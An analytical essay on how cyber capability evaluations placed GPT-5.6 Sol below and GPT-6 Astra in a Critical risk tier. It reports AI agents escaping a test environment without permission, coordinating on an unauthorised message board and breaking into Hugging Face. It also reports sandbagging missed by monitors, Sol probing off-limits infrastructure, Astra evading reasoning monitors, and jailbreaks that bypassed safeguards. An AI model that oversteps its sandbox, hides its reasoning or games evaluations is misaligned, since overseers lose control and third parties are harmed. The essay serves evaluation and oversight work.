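Anthropic looks for test awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. In 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how far to discount the results. The audits also examined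 the model's behaviour rather than its hacking ability, so they don't show whether it would hold back on a hacking test.

None of these results shows that a model has deliberately failed a cyber test. But if evaluators' monitors can miss most sandbagging, failing to detect it is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. This casts much more doubt on conclusions that a model hasn't reached a tier than on conclusions that it has, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

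### Whether full elicitation overstates the danger

Testing a model this hard may exaggerate what real attackers could do with it, because few criminals have a version that rarely refuses, dozens of agents working together, and engineers who know how to get the best from them. The developer's monitoring may also stop a long attack partway. If only the developer can get the model to show an ability, placing it in a higher tier could hinder defenders without preventing many attacks.

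However, refusals and monitoring affect residual risk, not the tier. Attackers may also get closer to test conditions than people who raise this objection assume. OpenAI ran its best automatically discovered jailbreak with its blocking system switched off, and Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards until they stopped that jailbreak completely, but AISI found others, often within hours, that also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Someone who stole the weights could avoid the developer's monitoring altogether.

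Money isn't much of an obstacle either, at least for shorter tasks. The 2026 hacking campaign reportedly cost about $5,000, enough for about 500 of AISI's $10 runs.

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators need results from both large and small budgets. Large-budget results indicate what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and small-budget results indicate how many other people could do the same. To rule out a capability, evaluators should give more weight to the large-budget results, because states and large criminal groups can afford those budgets.

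Evaluators can set the test budget at the most that the attackers they are concerned about could plausibly afford; it need not be unlimited. Better tools and more time let a model use the ability it has, but evaluators should avoid supplying knowledge it lacks, such as which flaw to pursue.

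## How GPT-5.6 Sol was placed below the Critical tier, and the dispute that followed

The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the largest model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI published their system card on 9 July 2026 and placed all three at High in cybersecurity, below Critical. The day before, AI agents in one of the company's hacking tests had reached the public internet without permission. The agents broke into Hugging Face over the following weekend, and critics soon asked whether OpenAI had a Critical model.

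### The argument in the system card

OpenAI's case against a Critical classification takes up only a few paragraphs of the card. With its unstated assumptions added, it goes like this:

1. A model is Critical if it meets either the exploit condition or the operation condition.
2. A model that met the exploit condition would produce at least one working exploit of critical severity, given a large budget and a set of widely used, hardened programs to attack.
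3. Sol had both and produced no such exploit in standard configurations.
4. A model that met the operation condition could attack hardened targets autonomously from start to finish.
5. In testing, Sol couldn't do this.
6. Sol therefore meets neither condition and is below Critical.

Steps 2 and 4 are the assumptions. Step 4 is safe, because a novel attack carried out from a stated goal is one kind of autonomous, end-to-end attack. Step 2 is much less certain, since even a Critical model might fail if the budget were too small or the targets unusually hard.

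The evidence for step 3 comes mainly from VulnLMP, OpenAI's research campaigns against browsers and other widely used software. Sol kept these campaigns going for days. It wrote inputs that crashed the programs, worked out the cause of the crashes and, in its best runs, turned memory errors into exploit primitives, which let it read or change a program's memory or divert the program from its intended instructions. It never combined these primitives into a full exploit chain.

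OpenAI attributed the failure to poor judgement about exploit development rather than too narrow a search. Sol struggled to decide which leads deserved a lot of work, to turn crashes into exploit primitives, and to discard flaws that could only crash a program. OpenAI therefore counted VulnLMP as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical.

Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, had found a way to crash one program through a memory error but could get no further, whereas Sol gained a controlled primitive from the same flaw. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, inferred from the preview version of the card that Sol had got "reasonably close" to a complete chain. Since one new model had advanced from a crash to a primitive, the next might well reach an exploit. The rule-out was therefore likely to expire quickly, even if it was correct at the time.

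### How far the exploit evidence goes

OpenAI describes the campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time" and reports that Sol did not "independently" produce a full chain. Taken literally, the second statement would still be true if Sol had produced one with help. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI largely rules this out by stating that Sol couldn't produce a working exploit of critical severity in any of the tested programs.

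If software rather than experts redirected Sol, its failure is weaker evidence that it belongs below the Critical tier, because an attacker might write better software. OpenAI identifies what Sol was missing but doesn't explain why better scaffolding or further training couldn't provide it.

The phrase "in standard configurations" also limits the finding. It most likely refers to the programs' ordinary settings, with the usual features and defences switched on. That would be a sensible restriction, because an exploit that needs a rarely used feature threatens few people. But it leaves open whether Sol made critical exploits against programs with other settings, and many organisations change the defaults. If the phrase instead refers to how OpenAI set up Sol, the restriction is more serious, because attackers can choose an unusual setup. Naming the settings would have resolved the ambiguity.

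Step 2 also needs evidence that a Critical model would have passed VulnLMP. In July, OpenAI had not yet placed a model in that tier, so it had nothing to compare Sol with. In September, OpenAI could have checked the test by running VulnLMP on GPT-6 Astra, but retired it instead. Astra built a full chain against a browser in an expert-led assessment, which suggests that a Critical model can do what Sol failed to do, but the budgets, tools and targets may have differed from VulnLMP's.

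### Working zero-days in FrontierCyber

Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with a simple account of what Sol couldn't do, because Sol did make working zero-day exploits in FrontierCyber. The test groups its challenges into bands according to their predicted difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.5, July results | Sol, July results | Sol, September results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% |
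| Medium | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 (4%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0% |
| All | 11 of 205 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |

OpenAI's system card describes two flaws that Sol found. One let users with read-only access change and delete data in a widely used database. The other let a malicious phone app read other apps' private data. Irregular describes what appear to be the same flaws as more serious. According to Irregular, the database flaw also let the user run commands on the underlying computer with the database server's rights, and an experienced practitioner would typically have needed several days to find and exploit it. It also reports that the phone flaw let an app read, change or delete other apps' files, even on phones with the latest security updates.

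Irregular nevertheless reported that Sol had "clear limitations against hardened targets", so the company evidently doesn't consider every fully updated phone hardened. Under a looser definition of "hardened", Sol had already made zero-day exploits for several hardened systems without help. Whether it belonged below Critical would then depend on whether those systems amounted to "many" and whether the flaws covered "all severity levels".

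Sol probably didn't meet the "many" requirement. It solved about a tenth of the challenges, and at least one success used a flaw that the developers had already fixed in their public code. Irregular also found that GPT-5.5 had discovered the most severe of the flaws, so Sol hadn't reached a new level of severity. This is a good argument that Sol resembled its predecessor, but it supports ruling out the Critical tier only if OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 correctly.

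The nine failures on Elite challenges add little evidence, because a model that could solve a tenth of such challenges would fail all nine about 39% of the time.

### Why Sol's score rose to 34 of 226

The higher score comes from Irregular's September assessment of Astra, which compared it with Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber. Irregular doesn't explain why Sol scored higher than in July, but its figures rule out the simplest explanation.

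It is likely that the new challenges were much easier for Sol, that Irregular replaced many of the original 197, or that Sol solved some it had previously failed. If Irregular had only added 29 challenges and Sol had again solved only its original 19, Sol would have had to solve 15 of the 29 new ones, or about half, after solving only a tenth of the old ones.

The cause is more likely to lie in FrontierCyber itself than in better tools or prompts. Those could have helped Sol solve more of the old challenges, but if Irregular had become better at eliciting Sol's abilities in general, Sol's other scores should have risen too. Instead, its average fell from 28% to 27% on CyScenarioBench and from 91% to 85% on short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation.

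The higher score may partly reflect the kind of flaw the challenges require. In July, Irregular presented FrontierCyber as a test of finding and exploiting flaws that had no public write-ups. In September, it noted that a model could solve some challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration. If the September version included more such challenges, Sol's score could have risen without any improvement in its ability to find zero-days. Chance may also have contributed. If Sol's true success rate hadn't changed and the two sets of results were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

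In September, Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the predicted difficulty was a poor guide to how well Sol did. This is a separate problem for any argument based on Sol's failure in the Elite band, because such an argument also depends on those predictions.

This does not overturn OpenAI's conclusion, which depended more on VulnLMP. But anyone who relied on FrontierCyber in July used a score about a third lower than the one Irregular published two months later. A developer who uses such a score to rule out a risk tier should publish which version of the test and which scaffolding it used, so that others can tell whether a later rise comes from changes to the model, the tools or the challenges.

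### Weaker evidence on complete operations

VulnLMP is the only cyber test that OpenAI's card lists under the Critical threshold. It tests whether a model can produce a working exploit, so it can't show whether the model could devise a novel attack and carry it through. For step 5, OpenAI had to rely largely on results from Irregular and AISI.

Irregular found that Sol could not reliably carry out many kinds of operation from start to finish. It did worse on tasks that required quick decisions or coherent reasoning over a long period, and it was weak at operational security, which includes avoiding detection. AISI's results were more favourable. Sol usually completed one simulated company network but never a better-protected one. AISI added that real company networks are larger and more complex than either.

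These results show that Sol was unreliable, but OpenAI wrote in its summary that Sol was "unable" to carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets. That accurately describes the test results but is less well supported as a claim about Sol's limits. Sol solved seven of Irregular's 11 attack scenarios at least once, and neither organisation had published a test of Sol on a hardened network with human defenders.

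Sol's later failure on AISI's hardened Zero Energy range supports OpenAI's position. The range had no active defenders, which would normally make it easier, so this failure is a better reason to place Sol below the operation condition than anything in the July card.

### From Sol to Terra and Luna

OpenAI did not run a separate assessment to rule out Critical for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. It argued that because they were less capable than Sol on simpler tests, such as its capture-the-flag puzzles, the evidence that ruled out Critical for Sol also ruled it out for them. On the puzzles, Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Sol, Terra and Luna were all above OpenAI's High threshold. This was the first time OpenAI had rated the smaller members of a model family High in any category.

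The argument assumes that the models' abilities rise and fall together. A smaller model could in principle do worse on capture-the-flag puzzles but better at developing exploits, particularly if its developer had trained it to do so. The puzzles are a poor check on this because they don't test the judgement about leads that held Sol back. ExploitGym is a better check because it requires complete exploits. Sol led there too, while Terra performed much like GPT-5.5 and Luna much like GPT-5.4.

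At the prices announced with the preview, Terra cost half as much as Sol and Luna a fifth as much, so an attacker could buy five times as many Luna tokens for the same money. The extra attempts might let a smaller model catch up with a larger one, but this is unlikely to matter for the Critical tier. Sol did better than the smaller models on ExploitGym with the same number of tokens, and it still couldn't complete an exploit chain in VulnLMP with a large budget.

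Extending the finding to Terra and Luna was therefore reasonable, but it added no independent evidence for it. If someone showed that OpenAI had underestimated Sol, the company would have to test the smaller models directly, because a Critical rating for Sol wouldn't automatically apply to them.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers and decided to break in to get them, although no person had told them to attack the company.

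The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

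Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to a combination of models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model".

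That description overstated Sol's role. OpenAI's August accounts attribute the main break-in to the unreleased model, an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The prototype was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Sol's agents did much less. One ran code on a different Hugging Face server process by repeating an exploit that had worked for another agent. It obtained limited information, but the system denied its attempts to get wider access. Other Sol agents used credentials that were already exposed or that agents had shared, in one case to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset.

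The agents worked as a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts their number at about 1,200, all running in separate test environments. They exchanged credentials and discoveries on a message board they had set up without permission. The result therefore shows what many copies of a model could do by pooling their work, not what a single run could do.

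A third model took part in a separate break-in to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but not in the attack on Hugging Face. It came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that Astra wasn't involved.

### The case that a model had reached Critical

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported three critics' views in Fortune. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the internal model appeared to have met the Critical criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also favoured a Critical rating on "a plain reading" of the framework. He pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different routes and chained several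 zero-day exploits.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked if an escape from the test environment followed by an attack on another company didn't qualify as Critical. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions about the tier. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after the company completed its review.

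Johnson also identified the main weakness in the critics' case, which is the phrase "of all severity levels". He thought the phrase might require a model to demonstrate a more severe kind of exploit, such as one that gives control of an operating system's kernel. The agents did get full control of at least one Hugging Face machine, but this does not show that any single flaw was severe, because several moderate flaws can add up to a serious break-in.

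The exploit condition also requires "many" hardened critical systems. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, based on the first disclosure. OpenAI later described more, but the flaws still affected only a few products. The intrusion is good evidence that the research model could exploit zero-days without human help, but not that it could do so across many products.

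### A stronger argument from the operation condition

The critics would have had a better case if they had relied on the operation condition. A model meets that condition if it can devise and execute a novel attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The condition doesn't mention severity levels or require many systems.

The agents' goal was to solve their test tasks, and they worked out by themselves that they should attack Hugging Face to do it. This is more than the condition requires, since an ordinary attacker would at least name the victim. They also completed the attack and obtained private test material. OpenAI reports that the group "successfully completed its objectives".

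Novelty is easier to establish here than in most cases, because OpenAI's framework lists novel zero-days as an example of a novel operation, and the agents used several. OpenAI also called the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. A stricter reading would require the plan itself to be new. That is harder to meet because stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine are standard techniques, though few human attackers would meet that requirement either.

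The remaining question is how strong the defences were. The agents got some of their access through credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, so they didn't have to defeat every defence. Outsiders can't inspect how Hugging Face had protected the systems. But OpenAI's technical report concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Having warned other companies that the targets were hardened, OpenAI can't easily treat them as too weakly defended to count towards a tier.

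The framework doesn't limit the number of copies and allows a model to use tools, which weakens the objection that 1,200 cooperating agents aren't "a model". An attacker with enough money could also run a large group deliberately. A better objection is that the research agents trained while earlier agents were already using a message board and reaching the internet, so they may have learned some of their methods for getting out of OpenAI's environment that way. That experience would have been less useful for finding unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

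By OpenAI's own description, then, the research model probably met the operation condition. OpenAI would at least have found it hard to rule this out, and in February it had treated a model as High for that reason.

Epoch AI wrote that the ability to carry out an attack like the intrusion was unsurprising, because five sets of tests had already shown frontier models finding flaws in real software and exploiting them in realistic systems. The tests were ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges, and Irregular's CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber. Epoch's own index, which combines cyber tests into one score, showed large jumps for Sol and Anthropic's Mythos. AISI had also described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and tried to get into the test infrastructure.

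Epoch AI published this the day after the disclosure, so the judgement is partly hindsight. It also doesn't establish which tier Sol belonged in, because attacks that existing tests foreshadowed could still fall under High, which already covers automated operations against reasonably hardened targets. But if several of the tests cited in Sol's system card had foreshadowed an intrusion like this one, OpenAI should have treated them as a warning about the operation condition as well as evidence that Sol was High.

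### Whether the research model ever had a tier

OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly assigned the research model a tier. It calls the model "highly capable" and explains what it did, but doesn't compare those actions with the conditions for High and Critical. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework. The technical report confirms that both bodies have roles in reviewing the investigation, but doesn't assign the model a tier.

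When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical designation on 1 September, it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level". The research model therefore never received a Critical designation before that date. Fortune (2026) described Astra more narrowly, as the first Critical model OpenAI planned to release, which would have allowed for an earlier Critical model that stayed inside the company. It is unknown whether OpenAI formally assessed the research model as High or never assessed it at all.

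The lack of a release plan wouldn't have exempted it, because OpenAI's safeguards for developing a Critical model apply "irrespective of deployment plans".

In practice, OpenAI took steps that resemble the response to a Critical model. It deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. These measures dealt with the immediate danger, but only after the intrusion. A classification would still have shown how OpenAI applied its vaguest words to a real attack.

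METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, sent three people to investigate at OpenAI for a total of six days. They accepted no payment and concentrated on why the agents acted as they did between 7 and 13 July and how they cooperated. They did not assess which tier the model belonged in.

The critics' second complaint, which applied even if both models were only High, concerned the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires before large-scale internal use. In February, OpenAI had defended not having some of these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that they were required only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated. Johnson told Nolan that the model behind the intrusion clearly had such autonomy.

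It's unclear under the framework whether a capability test counts as large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't. But OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that it hadn't been monitoring every run in which models used tools. It later estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What the intrusion shows about Sol's rule-out

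The intrusion is only weak direct evidence that Sol itself was Critical. Sol's agents repeated someone else's exploit, used credentials that others had found, and tried and failed to get wider access. A model could do all of that and still be High. The critics were judging from OpenAI's first disclosure, which didn't yet separate the two models' contributions, so their argument applies much better to the research model than to Sol.

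However, Sol's small part in the incident doesn't prove that it couldn't have done more, because the accounts don't establish that it had the same opportunities as the research model. Sol also seems to have been prone to overstepping limits. When OpenAI later simulated the situation, Sol tried to get into off-limits infrastructure in 56% of tests without production safeguards.

The research model's size casts more doubt on the decision to rule out Critical. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to Sol, so it probably didn't succeed because it was much larger. Training for persistence and cooperation seems to have made a substantial difference, although OpenAI says it also trained the model for other abilities. Someone who stole Sol's weights could attempt similar training, so the safety margin below Critical may have been small.

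The intrusion also exposed a gap in the tests. In VulnLMP, Sol searched the source code of individual programs for severe flaws. At Hugging Face, agents attacked a live service without its source code and combined new flaws with exposed credentials. A model could fail to build a browser exploit and still succeed in an attack of this kind, so VulnLMP alone couldn't rule out that Sol met the operation condition.

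On 7 August, OpenAI again described Sol as High rather than Critical, in the same announcement in which it said Astra might be Critical. It also treated a new version of Sol, released later that month, as High.

OpenAI was probably right to place Sol below the Critical tier. Sol built no full chain in VulnLMP, played a limited part in the Hugging Face intrusion and later failed on AISI's hardened range. But in July, OpenAI had good evidence only on the exploit condition, and it had published no test that could rule out the operation condition as confidently. After the intrusion, it should have tested again whether Sol could be ruled out of the Critical tier, this time with Sol attacking copies of live services, without source code and with many agents sharing their work. It should also have tested a version of Sol with the research model's training in persistence and cooperation, since that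 was the most obvious way for an attacker to close the gap.

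## How GPT-6 Astra was placed in the Critical tier

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It told Axios first (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), then published the conclusion the next day. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and released the model on 3 September.

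Strong preliminary results were enough for the precautionary designation in August, but the September finding needed positive evidence that Astra met one of the two Critical conditions. OpenAI's explanation closely followed the wording of the exploit condition and didn't mention complete attacks, so the case for the designation depends mainly on how well Astra finds and exploits unknown flaws.

### Two exploits without expert guidance

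The most important evidence comes from long tests supervised by OpenAI's security experts. In most research of this kind, according to the system card, a person directs the AI agent by choosing which part of a program to examine, contributing ideas and steering the agent away from dead ends. In these tests, the experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to share their knowledge or influence the direction of the research. This removes the main ambiguity of the VulnLMP campaigns, in which it was unclear who had redirected GPT-5.6 Sol.

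Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, and a few common tools such as debuggers. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

One target was a widely used browser. Astra found several unknown flaws and after 29 hours had an exploit chain that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, so they asked Astra to adapt the chain to that release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

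The experts' intervention in the browser test is only a weak reason to doubt that Astra worked autonomously. Although they noticed that the first exploit was incomplete and set a new goal, an attacker's model working alone would probably have discovered the problem when the exploit failed against the public version. The experts chose the target but left the method to Astra, which did the additional 12 hours of work on its own. However, OpenAI describes human interaction as "minimal" rather than absent, and a full record of the messages would be better evidence than its description.

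OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system test also differ. On 1 September it wrote that Astra had chained several flaws together. According to the system card, published two days later, Astra found several flaws but used one of them to complete the exploit. The difference doesn't affect the tier, since an exploit that gives full control is severe however many flaws it uses. OpenAI withholds the product names and methods because some systems may still be unpatched, so for now only the maintainers it notified can check the details.

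### Results from benchmarks and Irregular

OpenAI's refreshed version of ExploitBench contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws newer than Astra's training data. Astra's success rate was 31.5%. It scored 100% on the original benchmark, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the original gives partial credit and combines the results of five attempts. Although OpenAI had supplied known flaws, Astra also discovered two flaws unknown to V8's maintainers (zero-days) and used them in its exploits.

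Sandbox Bench provides more evidence of Astra's zero-day ability. Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22 targets, and Sol against one. Astra beat four of the five runtimes (software that executes other programs), five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three proxies that control what traffic can leave a network. All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days, so at least nine of Astra's successes presumably involved a zero-day.

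Irregular's tests cover a wider range of products. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. Not every success was a zero-day, but Irregular describes several that were:

- In a widely used open-source database, Astra found a memory error that let anyone with network access run commands on the server. The flaw affected the latest release.
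- In the JavaScript engine of a common browser, it found a flaw that let it run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it.
- On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to change or delete them.

Irregular also estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Astra was more capable than Sol at this work and cheaper to use, which makes retries easier.

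### How the evidence fits the exploit condition

| Part of the condition | Strongest evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | The browser chain, the operating-system exploit and the V8 zero-days | Outsiders can't yet check the details |
| All severity levels | Exploits ranging from changing text messages to taking over a computer | Very little |
| Many systems | A browser and an operating system, plus less well-defended products in other tests | How many targets Astra failed to break in OpenAI's expert-led tests |
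| Hardened real-world critical systems | The official browser release and a hardened operating-system configuration | Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target |
| No human intervention | Experts couldn't contribute ideas or directions | They set a second goal in the browser test |

One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems in the ordinary sense. OpenAI writes that Astra's targets included these two, so there may have been others, but it doesn't report how many Astra attacked without success. That number matters because two successes in two attempts would suggest a broad ability, while two in forty would suggest luck or that these products happened to suit Astra.

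However, the condition concerns what a model can do, and no developer can test every hardened product, so an assessor has to generalise from a sample. A browser and a kernel are a good start because they differ in code and defences, and skilled researchers have studied both for years. Irregular's tests and Sandbox Bench add databases, phones and other software, most of it less well protected. A model that can defeat two of the best-defended kinds of software, along with a variety of easier ones, can probably defeat many of the products in between. This inference is reasonable, but OpenAI could have made it much stronger by publishing the number of targets.

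Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict the designation. The simplest explanation is that the two organisations tested the model differently. In the browser test, OpenAI let Astra work for 41 hours in total, with dozens of agents and web access. Irregular tested it without public internet access and doesn't say how long each attempt could last. Irregular's standard for a fully hardened target may also be stricter than OpenAI's standard for a hardened one.

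The failures in Irregular's tests don't invalidate the successes in OpenAI's, but they do affect how many systems count toward the "many" that the Critical tier requires. If only fully hardened systems qualify, Irregular's tests add none, and the published total is at most two.

Developers' incentives mostly favor avoiding a Critical label, which is another reason people might trust one. But the label could also help OpenAI commercially. Fortune reports that the company was courting customers for defensive cybersecurity and considered those sales a crucial source of revenue, and a reputation for exceptional hacking skill helps to sell such a product.

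OpenAI was right to place Astra in the Critical tier. It had good evidence for every part of the exploit condition except "many", and enough evidence for that part that ruling it out would have been indefensible. The precautionary designation of 7 August would have led to the same tier.

### Zero Energy and the operation condition

In September, OpenAI had much less evidence that Astra could run a complete operation against a hardened target. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had completed before. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. However, Irregular's summary doesn't describe the defences in these scenarios.

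Better evidence came from the British government three months later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that it built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network had gone through threat modelling and a security design review, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. AISI gave the models no human help and switched off their cyber safeguards.

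GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it finished and that an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78%, though only on this network.

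The runs were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI found a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI measured capability rather than the risk that remains with safeguards on, so someone without access to an unrestricted version couldn't simply buy the same result at that price.

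The Zero Energy test supports the operation condition because the models worked alone against a network with strong defences and had no planned route to follow. AISI reports that both models did original security research during the test, which is much better evidence of novelty than completing a range with steps arranged by its designers. Independent experts would still have to judge whether the attack plans were new.

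The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the results are weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. There was also no security team watching the network, which may matter more for Astra than for a model with more even skills. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden. In Irregular's short tasks, it succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in vulnerability research, but only 52% of the time in avoiding detection, compared with 51% for Sol.

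AISI concluded that its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. That is a fair reading if "hardened" refers only to how a network is built. If it also requires active defenders, Zero Energy shows that the models met most of the operation condition, and a test against such defenders would have to establish the rest. Astra is Critical either way, because meeting the exploit condition is enough.

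The speed of progress surprised AISI, which designed the test, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

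### What changed inside OpenAI

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in the summer of 2026, not all of them because of Astra's tier. It paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

The Astra finding led directly to a narrower pause, which covered only the internal activities with Astra that didn't meet the security requirements of 7 August. OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations that run high-risk tests. When OpenAI explained the wider slowdown on 18 August, it cited both the intrusion and the early evidence about Astra, so some of the new safeguards had two causes.

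OpenAI's main protection against Astra acting without permission was training it to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI also monitored the model's reasoning and actions, but this became less dependable with Astra, which controls what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol does. When OpenAI told the models to reason in a particular way, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters or thinking about something unrelated, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors in sabotage tests when OpenAI told it to.

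OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions in ordinary tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face intrusion, Astra did not try to attack the surrounding infrastructure. These results reduce the concern, but Astra, the first Critical model, is still harder to monitor through its reasoning than the High model before it, so monitoring its actions matters more.

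### Who can use Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted what most people can do with it. The safeguards are meant to stop users outside OpenAI's vetted-access programme from using agents to search for flaws on a large scale or from building exploit chains. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at launch.

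OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders. By default, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Approved users still face limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

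OpenAI designed these safeguards around three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI also ran its own searches, using access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and found new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added protections against them and continued testing.

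Monitoring also covers unauthorised actions by customers' agents, in addition to the usual concern with malicious users. It runs alongside the agent, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause certain requests made through OpenAI's API, because it can't link them into a single conversation.

### Whether OpenAI had to halt development

Read literally, the framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model covers all development, including work that is already well protected. In July, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI seemed to expect something similar for the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The same reading would apply to Astra.

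OpenAI evidently reads the duty more narrowly. It paused the work that lacked the new protections and described the tier as requiring stronger safeguards during development and before release. By the time it placed Astra in the tier, it had concluded that the model's safeguards were good enough for release, so on this reading it had nothing left to halt on 1 September.

The wording partly supports OpenAI, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which could take just a few weeks. But without a published Critical standard, outsiders can't check whether the safeguards were adequate.

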